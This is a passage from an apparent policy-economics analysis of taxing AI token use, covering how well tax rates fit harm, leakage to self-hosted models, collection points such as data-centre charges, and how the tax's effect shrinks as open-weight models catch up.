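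The loss from a wrong tax rate grows with the square of the error. A tax that is $1 too high stops some uses that were worth having. A tax that is $2 too high stops about twice as many, and the average loss on each is also twice as large, so the total loss is about four times as large. A government choosing the best rates therefore has to minimize the sum of squared errors, as in a regression.

Jacobsen and colleagues applied this to American fuel-economy standards, which in effect tax cars by the fuel they use per mile. The standards ignore how far people drive a car before it is scrapped, which also affects its lifetime emissions. Predicting lifetime emissions from fuel economy alone gives an R-squared of 0.29, so the standards capture only about a quarter to a third of the gain. When the only flaw was an outdated laboratory test of fuel economy, the R-squared was above 0.97, so almost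 none of the gain was lost.

Suppose four kinds of AI use account for equal numbers of tokens, and the tax office can tell only whether a person or an agent is in charge.

| Kind of use | Harm per million tokens | Flat tax | Tax with two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person chatting | $0.50 | $2 | $1 |
| A person checking a model's code | $1.50 | $2 | $1 |
| An agent sorting office files | $2 | $2 | $3 |
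| An agent with open internet access | $4 | $2 | $3 |

The squared errors add up to 6.5 for the flat tax and 2.5 for the tax with two rates. R-squared is 1 − 2.5 ÷ 6.5, or 62%, so taxing agents and people at different rates would achieve 62% of the improvement that a perfect set of rates would make over a flat tax.

The flat tax always has an R-squared of zero because it is the baseline for the comparison. R-squared therefore can't measure the gain from introducing a flat token tax where there was none, or the loss from the gap. The method assumes that overcharges and undercharges cancel out, and that products with similar errors are not especially close substitutes. Self-hosted tokens break the first assumption, since a tax on APIs undercharges every one of them. Including them would require the more general formula in the same paper, which requires knowing how use on each route responds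 to a tax on each of the others.

Even for the API routes, the calculation would need an estimate of harm per token for many kinds of use, and a record of what a tax office could observe about each, such as the model, the price and whether a program made the call. Knowing how strongly each kind of use responds to price would also help. API companies have some of this information in their misuse records, but no published dataset estimates harm in dollars by type of use. Serious incidents are so rare that chance would dominate any estimates. Jacobsen and colleagues show how such noise lowers R-squared. If nine-tenths of the variation in estimated harm were chance, even a perfect tax would have an R-squared of only 0.1.

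### Adding other collection points

A government can also shrink the gap by collecting at additional points. In the next table, "full" means that a charge covers nearly all domestic use on a route and rises with use. "Partial" means that the charge covers only some of that use, or stays the same however many tokens the user processes.

| Route | Tax on access | Charge at release | Levy on hardware | Compute providers and data centres | Self-reporting |
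|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's API | Full | No | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Third-party API for open-weight models | Full | No | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Rented general-purpose hardware | No | Partial | Partial | Full | Partial |
| Private cluster | No | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Consumer device | No | Partial | Partial | No | No |

Meters in data-centre chips would change "partial" ratings to "full" for every route except consumer devices, once older chips wear out. Self-reporting is rated "full" for the API routes only because their sellers already keep billing records. It is rated "no" for consumer devices because exempting them costs less than checking them.

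Suppose self-hosters process 10% of all tokens, with 4% on rented hardware, 4% on private clusters and 2% on consumer devices. A government then adds a data-centre charge to its API tax. It combines a tax on GPU-hours with a fee on large clusters, and covers 80% of the rented tokens and 30% of the private ones. That leaves 5.6% of all tokens untaxed. If private clusters must also report their use, and the taxed share of their tokens rises to 75%, the untaxed share of all tokens falls to 3.8%. The newly taxed tokens are as harmful as before, so the denominator of the formula stays the same, and E is ρ times the untaxed share of all tokens, divided by 1 − s + ρs.

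| Taxes | Tokens left untaxed | E if ρ = 1 | E if ρ = 2 | E if ρ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API tax only | 10% | 10% | 18% | 36% |
| API tax and data-centre charge | 5.6% | 6% | 10% | 20% |
| The same, plus self-reporting by private clusters | 3.8% | 4% | 7% | 14% |

These figures assume that the tokens left out are no more harmful than those the new charges cover. But a fraudster has more reason than a hospital to rent from a foreign cloud or leave a server undeclared. If the tokens left out after the data-centre charge are twice as harmful as the covered self-hosted ones, E at an average ρ of 2 is 13% instead of 10%. The charge would then cover 44% of self-hosted tokens but only 28% of the harm they cause.

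The tax rate matters as much as the coverage. H.R. 10102 would charge only about 0.3 cents per million tokens, so counting those tokens as taxed would lower E but hardly reduce the harm.

A data-centre charge that matched the harm would also allow a higher tax on APIs. Suppose λ is 20% and three-quarters of the tokens that move go to rented hardware. Once the charge covers rented hardware, only the remaining 5% counts as leakage, and with ρ at 2 the best API rate rises from 60% of r to 90%.

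In *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage*, Fowlie (2008) simulated a carbon market for California's electricity. She found that exempting producers in other states achieved only about a third of the emissions reductions that covering all producers would, at more than twice the cost per ton. The loss may be smaller for AI as long as self-hosting remains inconvenient, whereas California's utilities can buy power from a neighbouring state without changing anything for their customers.

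### Harm that doesn't follow the token count

All of these formulas treat harm as proportional to tokens. This is plausible for accidents, since an agent that runs twice as long has roughly twice as many chances to go wrong, but much less plausible for crime. The $1 million break-in in the earlier example would incur $200 of tax at the corrective rate, too little to deter the criminal. The same rate would triple the price for an honest customer who pays $1 per million tokens. The tax would then mostly drive harmless tokens off the API, and total harm would fall by much less than the formulas predict, even without leakage.

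The five routes also leave out tokens that developers generate for their own purposes, like those behind the break-in at Hugging Face. If such use made up another 10% of all tokens and had the same ρ of 2 as self-hosting, a tax only on sales would miss 33% of the harm instead of 18%.

The model fits a single catastrophe only when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. Suppose 100 groups a year try to cause one, 60 through APIs and 40 by self-hosting, and taxes and monitoring together stop all 60 API users. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the yearly risk falls from 9.5% to 3.9%, roughly in proportion to the number of groups stopped. If each has a 1 in 20 chance, the risk falls only from 99.4% to 87%, because at least one of the 40 self-hosting groups would probably still succeed. When a few attempts are enough to cause a catastrophe, the government needs to stop nearly all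 of them, and a tax is a poor way to do that because anyone willing to pay it can continue.

### What a tax can gain before open models catch up

E for a dangerous ability changes over time. When the ability first appears in a closed model, self-hosters don't have it, so E is close to zero and the API tax can cover nearly all of its use. Open-weight models that need a server seem to gain the ability within about four to seven months, and models that fit on a consumer graphics card perhaps within a year.

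Suppose a new hacking ability would do $10 million of harm a month for a year, after which defenders will have fixed the flaws it exploits. Suppose also that an API tax would prevent half of this harm if nobody could self-host a model with the ability, or $60 million over the year. If an open-weight model catches up after six months and λρ then rises from zero to 0.8, the tax prevents $5 million a month in the first half of the year and $1 million a month in the second, or $36 million in total. If the open-weight model catches up after four months instead, the tax prevents $28 million.

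The lag helps only defenders who can act quickly. Even if it lasts six months, a hospital that needs two years to replace an old system is protected for only a quarter of that time.

The best rate therefore changes with a model's age. For a new closed model with no open equivalent, λρ is near zero and the tax can equal the full harm. If λ reaches 40% a year later and ρ is 2, the best rate is 20% of r. A government could publish a schedule that lowered the tax on each model as open-weight models caught up. But this would make the newest models the most expensive to use, so some customers would stay on older ones with weaker safeguards.
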